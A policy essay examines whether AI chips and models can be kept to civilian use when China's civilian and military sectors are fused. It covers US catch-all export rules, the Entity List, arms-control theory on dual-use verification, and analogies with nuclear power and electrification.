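# Can AI capability be divided into civilian and military use when the two sectors are fused?

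## End uses, end users and the fusion of military and civilian work

Governments that sell advanced technology abroad have long tried to supply civilian customers while keeping the same goods from foreign armed forces. Since 2022 the United States has done this with the most powerful AI chips, which exporters need a licence to send to China. AI companies try something similar with terms that forbid certain uses of their models. Both approaches depend on telling civilian uses from military ones, which is difficult when the same universities and companies work for both sectors.

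Suppose a university laboratory buys eight AI chips to study how cranes should move containers around a port, and lists only that purpose on the order form. The laboratory also has a contract with the navy. If a student runs the navy's project on the chips, that use is plainly military. The use is harder to classify if the student only reuses the port software on an ordinary computer to plan naval supply runs, or if the chips are never used for navy work but the laboratory's staff get better at a kind of problem that the navy also has.

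Two real cases come close to this. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the American research group C4ADS, describes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two Nvidia data-centre chips and ten gaming cards. The stated purpose was remote control of a container terminal. The university has also supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a defence manufacturer. Nothing ties the chips to warships, and the university had not yet awarded the contract. According to a Reuters review carried by NDTV, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises a laboratory with eight of Nvidia's H200s, a powerful chip that Washington now lets vetted Chinese customers buy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found from published award notices that the same university won seven AI-related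 contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in 2023 and 2024. It is unknown whether the professor's laboratory had any part in them.

Chips like these are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology that can serve both civilian and military purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. An item's end use is what somebody does with it, such as designing a missile or ranking adverts, and its end user is the person or organisation that finally uses it. One can be military while the other is civilian. The PLA Air Force Medical University sought eight H200s for medical AI and biosurveillance research, according to the Reuters review as printed in the Gulf Times. It is a military end user with a largely medical end use, while the port laboratory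 is a civilian end user with some military end uses. Diversion means the transfer of an item from its approved civilian use to a military one. Diverting a missile part usually involves sending it somewhere it shouldn't go, but diverting a chip may only involve running a different job on it.

### Where a line could run, and who can see across it

An AI capability passes through several stages before it is useful to anyone, and a government or company could try to separate civilian from military use at any of them.

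Chips are physical objects that a regulator can trace, whereas people can share data, algorithms and finished models with almost no effort, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. But a seller sees only the buyer and a stated purpose, and after delivery only the people who run the server know what it computes. Often the chipmaker does not know who the buyer is. C4ADS found that regional resellers had sold restricted Nvidia chips within large orders covering many products and vendors, and The Wire China found purchasers whose names were concealed in official procurement data. Engineers have proposed chips that verify their own location or that an authority could switch off remotely. Neither feature existed in available chips when the Centre for Future Generations reviewed them in 2024, and verifying location alone would not help with the port laboratory, because its chips never leave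 the building.

A laboratory can also rent computing power from a cloud provider, which knows which account pays, how many chips it uses and for how long. The provider could in principle look more closely, though customers generally expect it not to read their work. Bloomberg found two Chinese universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, seeking to rent H200s. Both are on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It was unclear whether either succeeded or why they wanted the chips. If the provider is a Chinese company, whatever it learns about its customers stays in China, and the American exporter knows only that it sold chips to a cloud provider.

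Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file for anyone to download, run and modify, and then cannot see what users do on their own machines. Export law also does little to restrict these models. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union's dual-use regulation exempt software that is generally available to the public, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that this leaves the status of general-purpose AI uncertain.

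A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers reach it over a network. The provider can see more of how customers use the model than any other outsider can, because every request and answer passes through its machines. It can prohibit certain uses through contract terms called an acceptable-use policy, and close the accounts of customers who break them. But the provider sees mostly text. A request for code to schedule deliveries to forty sites on limited fuel reads much the same whether the sites are supermarkets or ammunition depots.

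A provider also cannot track outputs such as code, translations, designs and analysis once a customer has saved them. The customer can give them to a colleague with a defence contract, or use them to train another model, a technique called distillation.

These stages also interact. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one server with eight chips is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons development or cyber operations. An official who counts only chips would record that server as a small academic purchase.

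### The item, the benefit and the delay

People who disagree about whether such controls work often judge them by different aims. Some ask whether a rule can keep a military from obtaining an item. Others ask whether it can keep the military from benefiting, since a military may benefit without obtaining the item itself. A more modest aim is to delay that benefit or make it more expensive.

Restricted chips have clearly got past export controls, at least in small numbers. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Beihang had bought a workstation with four Nvidia A100 chips, and that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a system with eight. The United States has banned sales of the A100 to China since 2022, and both universities are on the Entity List. It was unclear how the machines reached them. These two purchases don't show how many chips the controls stopped.

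Even if the item had not leaked at all, the military could still gain by spillover, when it uses knowledge, software or models that civilians produced with the item, or by substitution, when civilian imports free domestic resources for military work. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". If that is right, the PLA has little need to divert American chips, and substitution matters less because there is no military shortage for imports to relieve. The military could still gain by spillover, however. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Baptista that faster research could improve weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and that research need not happen in a military laboratory.

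Deng thought one server was enough to adapt a model, but added that the work would run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. A laboratory without H200s can therefore do the same work, but more slowly. A defender of export controls can concede every leak so far and still argue that the delay is worthwhile, but then has to say how long it is and what civilians lose by waiting too.

### Military-civil fusion in China

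Some American officials think civilian and military users in China cannot be told apart. The chair of the House Select Committee on China argued this in a letter to the Commerce Department, blaming China's policy of military-civil fusion. The chair cited Nvidia's technical help for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that was on no US blacklist and looked like an ordinary commercial laboratory, and asked the department to strictly enforce the rule that buyers of H200 chips certify non-military use, even if that means no H200s go to China. The DeepSeek case does show that a check of blacklists and public records can miss a great deal. Whether it is impossible in general to tell civilian and military users apart depends on how far fusion has gone.

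The policy began in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration. According to McFaul and colleagues, this encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian and dual-use products. The aim was to help the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* also describes the civilian economy as Deng's first priority. Getting civilian companies into defence work proved harder. According to *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, they struggled to raise the necessary capital through the 1990s and 2000s, and the PLA kept buying from its usual suppliers, partly out of familiarity and graft.

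Hu Jintao introduced a new term when he called for "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics". Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, date the call to 2007 and remark that few people in the United States paid attention. The term spread through the government's five-year plans, and Fritz, in *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, traces the same pattern in Chinese academic writing.

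The ambition grew much wider under Xi Jinping, who made fusion a national strategy overseen by a central commission. The Communist Party wrote it into its constitution in 2017. The strategy covers big data, infrastructure, logistics and mobilisation for war as well as weapons, and its stated goal is what officials call an integrated national strategic system. CNAS counted more than 35 dedicated investment funds since 2015, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion, but warned that some had raised or spent less than they claimed.

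CNAS interprets Chinese leaders' attention to fusion as a sign of weakness, since they would not need to keep demanding a fused economy if they already had one. It cites Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did any defence work. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong, could not get the licences needed to take part fully, which excluded many of China's leading technology companies. The 2 percent figure predates the present AI boom, but more recent commentary in War on the Rocks also describes a persistent divide between military and civilian actors. The term "fusion" therefore describes the policy's goal but is a poor description of any particular company.

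Chinese officials have lately used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not explicitly mention it, as Asia Times notes, though the plan calls for stronger integrated national strategies and capabilities. MP-IDSA's *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals* treats that phrase as fusion's successor. *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion* argues that Beijing dropped the term because it had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but kept the strategy. McFaul and colleagues call the motive unclear but also see no change in the goals. The change makes screening buyers harder, because companies and universities that once advertised their part in fusion now have less reason to.

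### The United States, and the power to refuse

The American armed forces rely on commercial AI companies too. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic's Claude became the department's most widely deployed frontier model, according to a congressional report summarised by Asia Times. Chinese scholars also call the American arrangement military-civil fusion, and CNAS found that Chinese experts regarded the United States as the most fused country. If an exporter in a third country applied the House committee's reasoning to American buyers, it would struggle to find a leading AI company that counted as purely civilian.

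American politicians usually say that China differs in using compulsion. As vice president, Mike Pence said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military" by law. CNAS looked for such a law and, as of January 2021, found none. A bill on fusion had been on the legislature's agenda in some form since 2012 without passing. There were broad duties that officials could interpret expansively, such as the 2015 National Security Law's obligation on citizens and enterprises to safeguard national security. In August 2026 China made its first major revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law in 16 years. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026) reports that the new text defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, and that it covers advanced technology. The system it describes includes companies and research institutes,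 and the authorities track resources in peacetime so that they can convert them quickly in war. This goes well beyond a vague duty, but it is still not the everyday sharing that Pence described.

Statutes may matter less than what happens when an official asks a company for something. CNAS thinks the Chinese state can get a particular technology from a particular company if it wants it badly enough, whatever the law says. Companies do stall. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it eventually handed over paper printouts, which were much less useful than digital files. But Didi was dealing with an internet regulator, and it is hard to know whether a company would try the same with the army. Many end-use rules rely on a buyer's promise, and a Chinese university may sign a certificate of civilian use in good faith but have no reliable way to honour it later.

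An American company can publicly refuse military work and sue if the government retaliates. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and continued to seek other Pentagon work. But the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise certain defence orders, and in March 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models.

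## The theory of dividing a dual-use good by its use

A buyer's promise of civilian use gives little assurance unless an outsider can check it. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in arms control, where rival governments agree to limit a weapon and each suspects the other of building it under cover of civilian work. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control deal has covered something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail. They trace much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

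One property is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell whether a state is using the technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether engineers develop the military and civilian versions in the same way, where it is deployed, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted into a military one. Warships between the world wars were easy to distinguish because they had large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked. The other property is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Drones score high on integration. Nuclear technology scores low because it does a few important jobs at isolated and expensive sites.

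If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals things outside the agreement, such as other weapons or a company's trade secrets, so the inspected state is likely to refuse it. Governments can often work around one of these problems but rarely both.

| | Few uses in either sector | Many uses in both sectors |
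|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | Agreements with limited inspection or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" with almost no agreements (drones, cyber weapons, satellites from the 1970s) |

The most persuasive evidence comes from cases in which the same two governments negotiated as the technology changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments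 agreed to limit missiles. Anti-satellite weapons, however, became harder to limit. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and by the 1980s so many forces and industries relied on satellites that Washington would not risk letting Soviet inspectors near them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. One of them was already stalling when the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, so it is hard to blame the failure on bad relations alone.

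Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They argue that any sign of military use will probably lie deep in a system's code, and that states won't reveal code that also underlies much of their economy and armed forces. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, and accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their placement of AI is a forecast from a theory they tested on 24 technologies, all weapons or weapon platforms. They left out components such as microprocessors, and only five of the 24 technologies fell in the dead zone.

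Export controls also differ from treaties because an exporter can refuse a sale without anyone's consent. It needs consent only to check how the buyer uses the goods afterwards. An official checking a data centre for weapons simulations might have to examine every customer's work. The theory therefore gives good reason to doubt that the United States can sell its chips to China and verify their use, but little reason to doubt that it can withhold them altogether.

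But the technology can't be the whole explanation. Washington has worried much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, though chips are equally dual-use in both places. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, argues from contrasts like this that distinguishability also varies by country. One source of ambiguity is the relationship between state and business, because a company that must put the state's aims before its own is easier to press into handing over technology. Another is civil-military integration, here meaning how far the defence and civilian industries share technology, staff and factories. The two don't always go together, since a state-owned enterprise may make only consumer goods and a private contractor may make only weapons.

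Kot uses this to explain why American controls moved from named buyers towards whole categories of technology for the whole of China. If officials bar one company, a new one can take over its purchases under another name, and officials must start again. Once they think this is normal in a country, they restrict the whole country. The thesis rests on a single case. Kot also warns against contrasting American markets with Chinese state capitalism too neatly, citing research that found public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese. The thesis is also about foreign officials' suspicions, which can grow even if no chips are transferred.

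### Three routes from civilian imports to military gain

How much a military gains from civilian imports depends on how the gain reaches it. In a hypothetical example, a country has 40 domestic AI chips, 10 held by the military and 30 by civilian companies. It then imports 100 chips on condition that only civilians use them.

| | Domestic chips in civilian hands | Imported chips in civilian hands | Chips in military hands |
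|---|---|---|---|
| Before the imports | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| After the imports | 30 | 100 | 10 |
| Substitution: companies release 20 domestic chips | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Diversion: companies hand over 20 imported chips | 30 | 80 | 30 |

Substitution and diversion both leave the military with 30 chips and civilians with 110, but only diversion breaks the rule. An inspector who traced every imported chip would detect diversion but not substitution, which leaves all 100 in civilian use.

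An exporter may still prefer substitution to diversion, because substitution gives the military at most the 30 domestic chips that civilians already had. Diversion could in principle give it all 100 foreign chips, which are presumably better. Once imports have replaced the 30 domestic chips, importing a thousand more would free no more domestic chips for the military, unless domestic factories are still producing and can send it their new output as well.

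The imports' contribution to the military is also easy to overstate. If 20 domestic chips were sitting idle, the military could have had them without imports. If 15 of the 20 released chips can't run the military's software, its useful stock rises to 15, not 30. A determined government might also have requisitioned the 20 chips even without imports, leaving civilians with 10 chips instead of 110. In that case the imports did not increase the military's supply, but they spared the government a hard choice between military and civilian needs. Imports could even reduce the number of chips available to the military if they take so many customers from the domestic chipmaker that it cuts production.

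Now suppose the companies use their 100 imported chips to train a model, and the military copies it. This is spillover. Copying the file takes almost no resources, and no chips move. Training the same model on its own 10 chips would have taken the military at least ten times as long, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The size of the domestic stock doesn't limit this gain either, because any number of users can copy the same file.

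If the developer has published a model's weights, the military can download them, as military researchers have done. If the developer has kept them private, the military needs the company's cooperation or the power to compel it, so the relationship between state and business matters more than the number of chips. Even with a free copy, the military still has to find chips to run the model on, adapt it with its own data, and fit it into a weapon or planning system that soldiers will use.

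### Evidence from foreign aid and nuclear power

Economists refer to substitution as fungibility, and they have looked for it in foreign aid. Suppose a donor pays for a school that the government would have built anyway. The government can then spend the money it saves on soldiers, even though all the aid went into the school. Langlotz and Potrafke (2019) describe how a government can use aid as intended and still free up money for its military.

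The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, modelled military spending around the world from 1960 to 1999 and found that development aid was an important determinant. Langlotz and Potrafke used data on 124 recipient countries from 1975 to 2012 and found that aid had no effect on military spending across the full sample once they accounted for outliers. They did find an effect in countries that depended on aid and were prone to conflict. Substitution with chips probably also depends on the country's circumstances. It should be harder, because a government controls its own budget, whereas many companies own the chips, and somebody has to buy or seize the ones that imports free up.

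The closest historical parallel for spillover is civilian nuclear power. For *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation, signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann also examined the Indian and Pakistani programmes and concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation. If AI works similarly, careful screening of chip buyers would leave much of the risk in place, because civilians would still acquire skills that the military can use.

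Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since a country that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published replies to the article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Miller later tested a narrower version of the link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), counting a country as having a nuclear energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Between 1954 and 2000, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51 percent for these countries and 0.20 percent for the rest. Most of that gap disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, and none of the nine statistical models showed an effect clearly different from zero.

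Energy programmes didn't clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that had an energy programme while pursuing nuclear weapons succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. Miller acknowledges that these numbers are small, and with so few cases the tests could miss a modest effect.

Fuhrmann and Miller were partly measuring different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Scientific help may spread the ability to make weapons, while a reactor programme may bring restraints. Miller describes two such restraints. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a secret weapons programme alongside them is easier to detect. They also make sanctions more damaging, because most reactors need fuel that only a dozen countries manufacture.

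Neither restraint carries over well to AI chips. Buying a server doesn't open a laboratory to international inspectors. A chip keeps working after the exporter cuts off the buyer, though the buyer may lose technical support and access to the next generation of hardware.

### Why inspectors can count plutonium but not software

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons produce the material for a bomb, provided that international inspectors can verify its peaceful use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so inspectors cannot tell how it is being used just by looking at the building. But they can keep accounts of the material. They add what has entered a plant to what was already there, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they find. If some is missing, somebody may have diverted it. The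 method works because uranium and plutonium are physical substances, so any material moved from a power station to a warhead leaves a shortfall.

Governments also have to let the inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe think governments accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage on nuclear technology, but they raised no fears about other secrets. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

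An inspector could keep similar accounts of chips by recording serial numbers, which would reveal missing ones. The accounts would not show what the remaining chips had computed, or that their arrival had freed domestic chips for the army. The method fails completely for a model, because copying it leaves the original in place and the accounts still balance. The military also needs only one copy of a model, whereas it must accumulate a minimum quantity of plutonium before the material is useful. The nuclear comparison therefore offers some hope for controls on hardware, but only against diversion.

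### Whether a leaky line is worth drawing

The argument against partition, the attempt to supply civilians while denying the military, has four premises:

1. An outsider can't reliably tell civilian from military use by observing a chip or a model.
2. In a fused economy, chips, staff and software can move between civilian and military users, or the state can make them move.
3. An end-use rule covers the imported item. It doesn't cover the domestic chips that imports release or the models that civilians train.
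4. The military gains about as much through these gaps as it would by buying the item itself.

If all four are true, the exporter can supply both sectors or neither, so a rule meant to supply only one is mostly symbolic.

The premise that use is hard to observe is well supported for chips but less so for hosted models, whose providers can at least read the requests. How freely capability moves between the civilian and military sectors is a matter of degree, even in China. It's hard to dispute that end-use rules don't cover domestically made chips, though lawyers can argue about whether a model trained on restricted chips should be restricted too.

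The argument is weakest on the size of the gain. In the example, a military that could buy all 100 imported chips would have 110. If the rule stops diversion but substitution reaches its limit, the military has 40, so the rule still keeps 70 chips out of military hands. Spillover is the main difficulty, because a copied model works as well as the original.

The best reply to the argument is that a line between civilian and military use can still delay military work, raise its cost and make its supply of chips less reliable, even if some chips leak across. Suppose a military job would take one chip 300 months and can be split evenly among chips. With 10 chips it takes 30 months, with 30 it takes 10, and with 110 it takes under three. Smuggling could shorten the wait, but a laboratory that smuggles has to pay middlemen and may get no help from the manufacturer when something breaks. It also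 can't safely plan a five-year programme around a supply that one arrest might end.

This is a good reply to diversion and a reasonable one to substitution, but a much weaker one to spillover, because the military can get a published model on the day of its release. An exporter who mainly fears spillover would have to slow civilian training itself, and would then no longer be dividing civilian from military use. Delay is also worth little unless the exporter gains something from it, for example by staying ahead in the meantime.

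### Electricity, submarines and the civilian economy

Spillover can extend well beyond the copying of a model. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) study general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and need changes in other technologies to reach their full effect. Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces benefit from them through many separate applications and through more productive factories, and that the largest benefits take decades to arrive. Civilian industry does most of the development, so militaries with a strong civilian sector to draw on gain the most.

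Their main example is electricity. Writers in the 1890s imagined electric rays of destruction, but armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns. The US Army struggled to keep its electricians because, in the years before 1914, private industry paid them about $100 a month while the army paid a sergeant about $40. The army also gave up its preference for direct current because civilian industry was moving to alternating current and separate systems cost too much.

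Russia's military tried to electrify without a strong civilian industry behind it. It sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic companies, and its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But the country had too few skilled people and relied on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. When war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg, the army lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt its messages. The Germans obtained its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

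If AI resembles electricity, a few diverted servers matter less than the thousands of engineers who learn their trade on legally imported ones. End-use rules would then address the smaller risk. This is hard to reconcile with how American officials have defended their chip controls. Kot quotes Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, as saying in 2023 that the controls were "not designed" to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. But on Ding and Dafoe's account, a country's long-run military strength depends heavily on such modernisation.

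The Russian case also shows the danger of relying on foreign suppliers. An army that draws on a civilian sector running on imported chips may gain a lot in peacetime but run short of chips soon after the exporter stops selling. Whether exports strengthen a rival therefore depends partly on whether its companies use the imports to build skills and industries that would survive a cut-off, or buy them instead of developing their own products.

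The comparison is limited because it rests on one technology in one period, and because a strong civilian sector helps only a military that can work with it. Ding and Dafoe also suggested that AI's long gestation could last until around the 2050s. That estimate looks slow now that the Pentagon widely uses commercial models, though reorganising an army around a model takes longer than buying access to one.

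They also compared electricity with submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity, despite its weak shipbuilding industry. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea during the war. It needed only a fairly small group of skilled people to do this. Some military uses of AI may be more like submarines than electricity, because a small team can adapt one model for one weapon on one server. For those uses, a single diverted machine could matter a great deal, even in a country with a weak civilian AI industry.

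## What the rules prohibit and how they define military use

American export rules can stop a sale because of what the item is, who will receive it or what somebody will do with it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over dual-use exports, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates through the Export Administration Regulations. For item controls, the most familiar kind, BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology described by technical specifications, such as chips above a certain performance. Exporters need a licence to send listed items to particular countries. End-user controls apply to named organisations, mainly through the Entity List.

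End-use controls restrict sales based on what the product will be used for. They are the only American rules that try to directly separate a product's permitted uses from its prohibited ones. They are also called catch-all controls, because they can cover goods too ordinary to appear on any control list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that compliance staff know them well but think tanks and journalists rarely discuss them.

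### The catch-all rules

The oldest catch-alls date from the early 1990s and concern weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.2 of the regulations covers nuclear uses, 744.3 rockets and drones, and 744.4 chemical and biological weapons. A pump or a spreadsheet program may need a licence if the exporter knows it will help make such weapons, rockets or drones. For missiles, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* give a range of at least 300 kilometres as one threshold. CSET points out that the same rules already restrict exporting American AI models for such purposes.

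Later sections extend the idea to conventional forces and military intelligence, but less evenly.

| Section | Prohibited purpose or recipient | What it covers when the destination is China |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons | Any item under US jurisdiction |
| 744.21 | Military end use or military end users | Only items on a special list |
| 744.22 | Military-intelligence end use or end users | Any item under US jurisdiction |
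| 744.6 | Support by Americans for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Services, and items outside US jurisdiction |

Section 744.21, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, matters most for a port laboratory with a navy contract. It defines military end use in terms of military hardware. The definition covers building an item into a weapon and using any item that "supports or contributes to" the operation, upkeep, development or production of a weapon or other listed military item. Software that helps to design a torpedo clearly qualifies, but software that books sailors' dental appointments probably doesn't, because it has nothing to do with a listed item.

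The definition of a military end user fills much of that gap. The armed services, including the PLA Air Force Medical University, and the national police are military end users whatever they buy. The definition also covers any organisation "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, which makes universities hard to classify because the section sets no minimum share of revenue, staff or contracts. A broad reading might make the whole of Beijing Jiaotong University a military end user because of its seven PLA contracts, while a narrow reading would cover only the laboratories doing the work, and only if the work concerned military hardware.

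For Russia and Belarus, section 744.21 covers every item under US jurisdiction. For China, it covers only the goods listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*. That limit matters less for the best AI chips, because exporters already need a licence to send them to China. When officials learn that an item needing any kind of licence is bound for a military end use, they review the application with a presumption of denial. For these chips, the definition of military end use therefore serves mostly as a ground for refusing licences.

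BIS has tried to divide general-purpose chips by use before. Section 744.17, the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, requires a licence for processors that perform at least five billion calculations a second, but only if they are for military use or users in certain countries. An ordinary laptop now exceeds that speed many times over. The rule defines military use more narrowly than 744.21 does, covering processors built into weapons or into equipment designed for making or using weapons. It would not obviously cover an office computer used to design a missile, whereas the phrase "supports or contributes to" in 744.21 would. The broader wording suits AI better, because an AI chip used to design a weapon will rarely be part of that weapon.

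Section 744.22, which the Bureau of Industry and Security added in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), is stricter but covers fewer organisations. The section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, prohibits anyone from knowingly sending even a stapler to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department without a licence. An infantry unit could receive the same stapler without a licence if no other control applied.

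Section 744.6, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, restricts people and companies instead of goods. Americans may not perform any service that they know may help a foreign missile programme or Chinese military intelligence, even if every item involved is foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to extend this restriction to services for ordinary military end users, but the regulation in force in August 2026 still did not include the extension. Separate State Department rules require Americans to get permission before helping foreigners develop or use weapons. It is less clear that those rules would apply to renting out computers for general use, which is much less directly connected to weapons.

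### What an exporter has to know

Most of these prohibitions depend on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that the item will go to a prohibited use. CSET explains that it also includes wilful blindness, so an exporter who deliberately avoids learning the facts is treated as knowing them.

Exporters must also look for red flags, meaning odd circumstances that suggest a prohibited use, and resolve them before shipping. BIS's guidance gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. This check works badly for an engineering department, which has an obvious civilian reason to buy AI chips and may have a military one too.

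The test also applies to one transaction at a time. Suppose an exporter sells servers to 100 university laboratories and has good reason to think that ten will use them for military work. The exporter can be nearly sure that the military will benefit from its sales, but the chance for any one buyer is only one in ten, which is hard to call a high probability. Each sale may be lawful unless something sets that buyer apart. If the exporter reads a published notice awarding one of the laboratories a weapons contract, it can no longer treat that laboratory like the other 99.

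An is-informed letter lets BIS act where the exporter lacks such knowledge. It tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence, even if it didn't before. BIS can give this notice orally but must follow it with a written version within two working days. Section 744.21 requires BIS to find only an "unacceptable risk" of military use, which is a much easier standard to meet than high probability. Anthropic received a letter from the department in June 2026.

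The letter partly solves the problem of the 100 laboratories, because officials may have intelligence that a seller lacks. But they need to know which sale to worry about, and a letter to one company doesn't bind its competitors. An exporter who has knowledge of a prohibited use needs a licence even if BIS hasn't sent a letter.

BIS can use a related power to restrict whole categories of activity. In October 2022 it informed Americans that helping Chinese factories make advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction, and so required a licence. The requirement applied without proof that a particular factory's chips would go into a weapon. CSET observes that this put chipmaking on the same legal footing as nuclear weapons work, and leaves open whether the two should be treated alike.

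### Two lists, and the companies their members own

The Entity List saves exporters some of this guesswork. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list, and each entry specifies which items need a licence. The committee can add organisations that threaten American national security or foreign policy interests, so a listed organisation need not be military. BIS listed the Chinese chip designer Cambricon because of its ties to organisations that support the Chinese military, and extended the restriction to certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

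The 1260H list is easy to confuse with the Entity List, since both name Chinese companies with alleged military ties. The Defense Department compiles the 1260H list under a 2021 defence law. The list mainly affects the department's own purchasing and doesn't by itself block exports. The law covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, which can be read broadly. In January 2025, for example, the department added Tencent, which is best known for games and messaging. An exporter could still lawfully sell to a company on the list, but would find it harder to claim ignorance if the goods later turned up in a weapons laboratory.

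A company on the Entity List can set up an unlisted subsidiary, and for years BIS treated such a subsidiary as a separate organisation, though the connection was a red flag. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed organisation and 25 percent by another is covered. The rule does not automatically cover a company that a listed organisation controls through a 49 percent stake.

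The rule, meant to stop evasion through subsidiaries, was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce between Washington and Beijing, although CustomsMobile's *Control Policy* shows the ownership guidelines still printed in the regulations in July 2026. The rule was due to apply again from 10 November 2026 unless the government acted first. An exporter can at least check ownership in company records, unlike a laboratory's future projects.

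### The European clause

Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation is also a catch-all, but a narrower one. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the national authority tells the exporter that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether authorisation is needed. Member states may also act on an exporter's suspicions.

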